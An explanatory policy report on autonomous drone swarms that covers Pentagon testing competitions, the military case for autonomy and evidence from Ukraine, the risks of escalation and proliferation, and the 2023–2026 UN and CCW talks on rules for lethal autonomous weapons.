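The leaders of Project Agincourt want the Pentagon to choose which drones to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. They wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reported. Their approach would bring soldiers into testing early, much as GAO recommends. Exercises in Alaska, the Pacific and Europe would also expose swarms to more kinds of weather, terrain and jamming than one test range can.

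The results of the second Gauntlet in the Drone Dominance Program determined which companies would share the department's next large order (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Shephard Media reported that Swarm Defense developed its prototype bomber drone for the November event in two and a half weeks. Completing 3,000 trials in that time would have required about 170 a day. Such fast development is less of a concern if a person flies the drone and chooses its targets, but a swarm that selects its own targets would need much more evidence than a contest can provide.

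Competitions also tend to reward what judges can easily count, such as hits, range and price. To learn about attacks on the wrong targets, the organisers would have to put buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles among the real targets and deduct points for each one a swarm attacked. They would also have to change the scene between rounds so that companies couldn't train their software for it.

A swarm's errors in combat can harm civilians and friendly troops, and combat is a poor way to measure how often rare errors occur. If a swarm flew 40 missions without a known wrong engagement, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% per mission. A mistake can also go undetected if the drone's video ends at impact and nobody visits the site.

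Combat can't replace earlier testing under the current directive, because even an autonomous prototype normally needs fielding approval before a unit fights with it. Agincourt's managers could still use combat records to check whether the earlier tests predicted what happened.

Testers would need better records than a count of successful strikes. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones using his company's software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, RTVI reported. That is twice the 3,000 error-free trials in the calculation above. But people now confirm the targets the software selects, and Meier's figure doesn't show how many strikes hit the wrong thing. To judge what the software would do alone, they would need to know which software version each drone carried, what it proposed to attack, how often a person rejected the proposal, and what investigators later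 found at the site.

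## The military case for autonomy, its risks, and talks on international rules

The Pentagon argues that drone swarms should need less human direction because jamming will cut the link to operators, a war over Taiwan would need more drones than there are pilots, and rivals are building swarms of their own.

These premises concern whether swarms are useful. The debate often mixes that question with whether commanders can use swarms lawfully and whether a treaty would restrain America's rivals. The answers can differ, as with poison gas, which can be useful to an attacker but is illegal.

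### Jamming

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that drones that navigate by themselves hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for manually controlled drones. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs about seven manually controlled drones for each hit, but fewer than two self-navigating ones. These are wartime estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, but the difference is large.

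In most such attacks, a person picks the target on a screen and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming is usually worst. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate navigation and pursuit. It is a reason to automate target selection only when the target first appears after the drone has lost its link to the operator, as a mobile missile launcher deep behind the front might.

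Both armies in Ukraine also avoid radio jamming by controlling some drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones are more practical along a trench line than in the Taiwan Strait.

### Numbers

Admiral Paparo, who would command American forces in a war over Taiwan, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". He would need enough pilots for the drones flying at once, not for every drone the Pentagon owns.

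If US forces used 200,000 one-way drones evenly over 100 days, they would launch 2,000 a day. 200 pilots would be enough if each flight took half an hour and each pilot could manage ten a day. But if all 2,000 drones had to reach an invasion fleet in the same half hour, flying them by hand would take 2,000 pilots. The second case is closer to what planners fear, and it is a good argument for software that flies and coordinates the drones.

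It is a weaker argument for software that chooses the targets. If the fleet had 100 ships, operators would have to select 100 targets, whatever the number of drones. At 30 seconds a ship, ten operators would finish in five minutes, and a ship sailing at 20 knots would move about three kilometres in that time. Directive 3000.09 would also let an operator select a whole flotilla at once. Human selection becomes much harder if the targets are hundreds of small landing craft mixed with fishing boats, but recognition mistakes are also most likely in that situation.

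### Rivals

Russia already has the V2U, a drone that can reportedly pick its own targets. In 2020 the Chinese state company CETC released a video of a lorry launching dozens of small drones from tubes. The video is evidence that China was working on mass launches, but it does not show whether the drones could divide tasks among themselves or choose targets.

The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against enemy swarms. A base under attack by 200 drones may have only seconds to respond to each one, and interceptors that hit only other drones put few people at risk. The Pentagon's rules already exempt some supervised defensive weapons from senior review for similar reasons. But the United States doesn't necessarily need an attacking swarm that selects its own targets just because China has one. Chinese officials could reason the same way about American programmes, and both countries would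 then build weapons that neither might have wanted if the other had held back.

### What has been verified in Ukraine

Claims about AI in Ukraine come largely from companies with products to sell and from the two armies. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. Video of a drone hitting a tank, for example, does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

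The best-documented case of drones working together involves Swarmer, the Ukrainian company that has joined an American manufacturer in the Drone Dominance Program. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Swarmer's software let small groups of drones decide when each would strike, though people still assigned the targets. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Such groups meet the definition of a swarm, but coordinating three drones is much easier than coordinating a hundred.

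| Case | Main source | What the software did | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Just Security | Adjusted the flight path after the link failed | The final target groups |
| Swarmer's groups, 2024–25 | A Ukrainian officer and the company | Timed and ordered the strikes | The targets |
| Auterion's 6,000 strikes | The company | Proposed targets and guided drones to them | Confirmed each target |
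| Field near Bakhmut, around 2024 | The drones' maker | Reportedly chose what to attack | The area |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | New York Times investigation | Chose what to hit at the site | The site |

Only the last two cases involve software choosing targets. The evidence for one comes mainly from the maker, and in the other the drone missed. The war has shown that guidance software works under jamming, but there is no public record from it that would let anyone calculate how often drones that choose their own targets choose correctly.

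### Escalation at machine speed

Analysts worry most about encounters between two autonomous forces. Suppose an American and a Chinese swarm are patrolling the same stretch of sea, and a Chinese drone with a faulty position reading drifts towards an American one. The American software classes this as an attack and fires, and the Chinese drones fire back. If each response takes two seconds, the swarms can trade 15 in half a minute. A supervisor who takes seven seconds just to return to an interrupted task has little chance of stopping them early.

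Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive, has called this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and back up within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent body can halt fighting between two hostile navies.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, about a near-future crisis in Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. A single game can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is, because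 other players might have chosen differently.

Other experiments suggest that drones can also make a crisis calmer. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had groups of security professionals respond to the loss of a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. The groups retaliated less when the enemy had shot down a drone. In a similar real case, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people. But the drones in the games were remotely piloted, and people had time to think after losing one, so the experiment doesn't show that a crisis would stay calm if software could fire back by itself.

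The same finding can also be an argument against drones. If losing one kills no one and provokes little retaliation, a leader may send them on missions too dangerous for pilots. In a 2025 resolution, a United Nations committee listed a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones raise this concern too, and autonomy adds to it mainly by letting a government send many more drones without finding more crews.

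Accidents can happen even when no enemy swarm is involved. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The Patriot's operators were supposed to catch such errors, and a swarm could make dozens of them.

### Spread to other states and armed groups

Before November's UN conference on autonomous weapons, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain ones that target people unless states banned them, according to A News. Software is easier to spread than an aircraft because a copy costs almost nothing. The enemy may also be able to copy the recognition program from a drone that lands intact, unless the makers have protected the program.

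In 2021, UN investigators reported that government-allied forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. They described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone in autonomous mode, though many news reports treated the case as the first such killing.

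Armed groups can already carry out attacks with cheap drones flown by hand. The Islamic State group dropped small bombs from commercial models over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Autonomy would help them most by removing the need for trained pilots and by defeating jammers, the usual defence. A treaty among states wouldn't bind such groups, but it could oblige governments to control exports and prosecute sellers.

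### Ten years of expert talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then revised a draft over three years, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later 76 countries thought so, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer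 Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus in early September 2026. It includes the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that all the parties agreed on: one or more weapons and other components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the operator.

The UN description largely matches the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but differs in two ways that matter for swarms. First, it depends on what a system can do, whereas the directive's review rules depend on how the department intends to use it. If Anduril's Altius drones can choose targets, they could therefore fall within the UN description even when operators keep that choice. Second, the UN description covers combinations of parts, so it could include the planning software or scout drone that sends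 information to an armed drone.

The draft description of a lethal autonomous weapon system leaves it unclear how many parts such a system includes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, any sensor that might contribute to choosing a target could arguably count, and states might have to review its legality. The chair said that the meaning had not changed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) considered the description "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

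Negotiators cut other parts of the report to reach consensus. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states weakened the report by insisting on changes. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but two diplomatic sources also told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions.

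The American position is odd because the Pentagon already applies several of these ideas to itself. Its directive covers design and development, and it requires explainable technology. Its AI principles include "reliable" and "traceable". US officials may have feared that courts or rivals would interpret the same words differently in an international text. A treaty would also be much harder to rewrite than the directive.

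American officials argue that the law of war already governs how armies fight, so countries need guidelines more than a new treaty. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026) that the US position had hardened over the six months before the September meeting (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Russia, India and Turkey supported the US position. Washington formally approached at least six countries about the draft, and one diplomat took this as a sign that the United States was seeking consensus.

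All sides accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree over whether it is enough. The Red Cross argues that these weapons' effects are hard to predict and limit, which makes the law's protections for civilians hard to apply. The American argument is stronger over an empty sea than over a town, where present law leaves each commander to decide how much unpredictability is too much. The Red Cross wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, which would settle part of that question in advance.

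### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty have meanwhile used the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though these don't bind states. A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
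| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the first-round vote count for 2024, and the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the final count for 2025. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but reportedly joined Russia in opposition in 2025. Russia had already voted no in 2023 and 2024, and its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolution's aim "unacceptable".

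In the 2025 resolution, states called on the Geneva experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution did not start treaty negotiations, and the campaign, which wants a treaty, was disappointed that it did not go further.

The clearest public American explanation concerns a different resolution, on military AI in general, which passed the committee on the same day by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. This time, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution asked states to spend three days exchanging views in 2026, which is far from centralised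 control, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about where such talks might lead.

The United States did not reject all talks. In a statement to the committee that year, it called the Geneva expert group, where it can block a result, "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons.

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution. According to the Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. This request was stronger than the 2025 one, and it set up the argument at the convention's review conference a month later.

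### The November review conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

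The talks ran through the last night and ended in a compromise on the morning of 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, but any single party can block one.

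Russia appears to have been the main obstacle at the end of the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russian objections during the all-night session. The Los Angeles Times also reports that campaigners complained largely about Russia, but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries opposed a binding agreement, so a change in Russia's position alone would not have been enough to secure one.

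Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties have moved from listing possible elements to drafting an instrument but have given themselves until 2028 to do it. The Pentagon plans to open its Autonomous Warfare Command before then, in October 2027.

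### The 2023 declaration and allied policies

In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that serves as the US alternative to a treaty. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

Countries that endorse the declaration promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test AI systems for their intended tasks, and to train the people who use them. They also promise safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises closely follow Directive 3000.09. The commitments don't require a person to approve each strike, and no outside body checks compliance.

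The declaration is no help against a rival that hasn't endorsed it, but it is still useful among allies, who may have to fight beside each other's drones. If an American swarm operated from a British base, officers in both countries would want to know who could stop it.

Britain, a US ally, has shown interest in drone swarms that may conflict with its policy on autonomous weapons. In 2022 its defence ministry required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits before its launch. The government also said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. Its 2026 Defence Investment Plan includes a vision of lethal drone swarms, according to the Royal United Services Institute. A commander who limits where and for how long a swarm operates might satisfy the 2022 requirement,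 but the government has not defined "fully autonomous" precisely enough to show whether the term would cover such a swarm.

### Whether a treaty would restrain rivals

Supporters of American autonomous weapons fear that the United States would obey a treaty while Russia or China cheated. The fear is reasonable because cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval to attack can look identical to one that doesn't. A country could also load different software after passing an inspection.

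Treaties have also lost members when governments felt threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined it. In its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the campaign group Reaching Critical Will listed such withdrawals among the worries at that year's First Committee.

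But a protocol to the 1980 convention would bind only the countries that accept it. The United States could take part in the talks and refuse to accept the protocol unless Russia and China did too. The danger of being bound when they are not is therefore a stronger reason to set conditions for joining than to oppose negotiations.

Some rules would also be easier to check than others. Checking a ban on software that can choose targets would require access to the software. Violations of a rule against using autonomous weapons in towns would leave evidence, such as wreckage, video and witnesses, though investigators might still struggle to prove that no person had chosen the target. Countries could make this easier to prove by agreeing to keep records of how each weapon selected its target, as the Senate's defence bill would require for American weapons. A rival could falsify its records or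 refuse to share them, but the United States could still use its own to answer an accusation that one of its swarms had attacked civilians.
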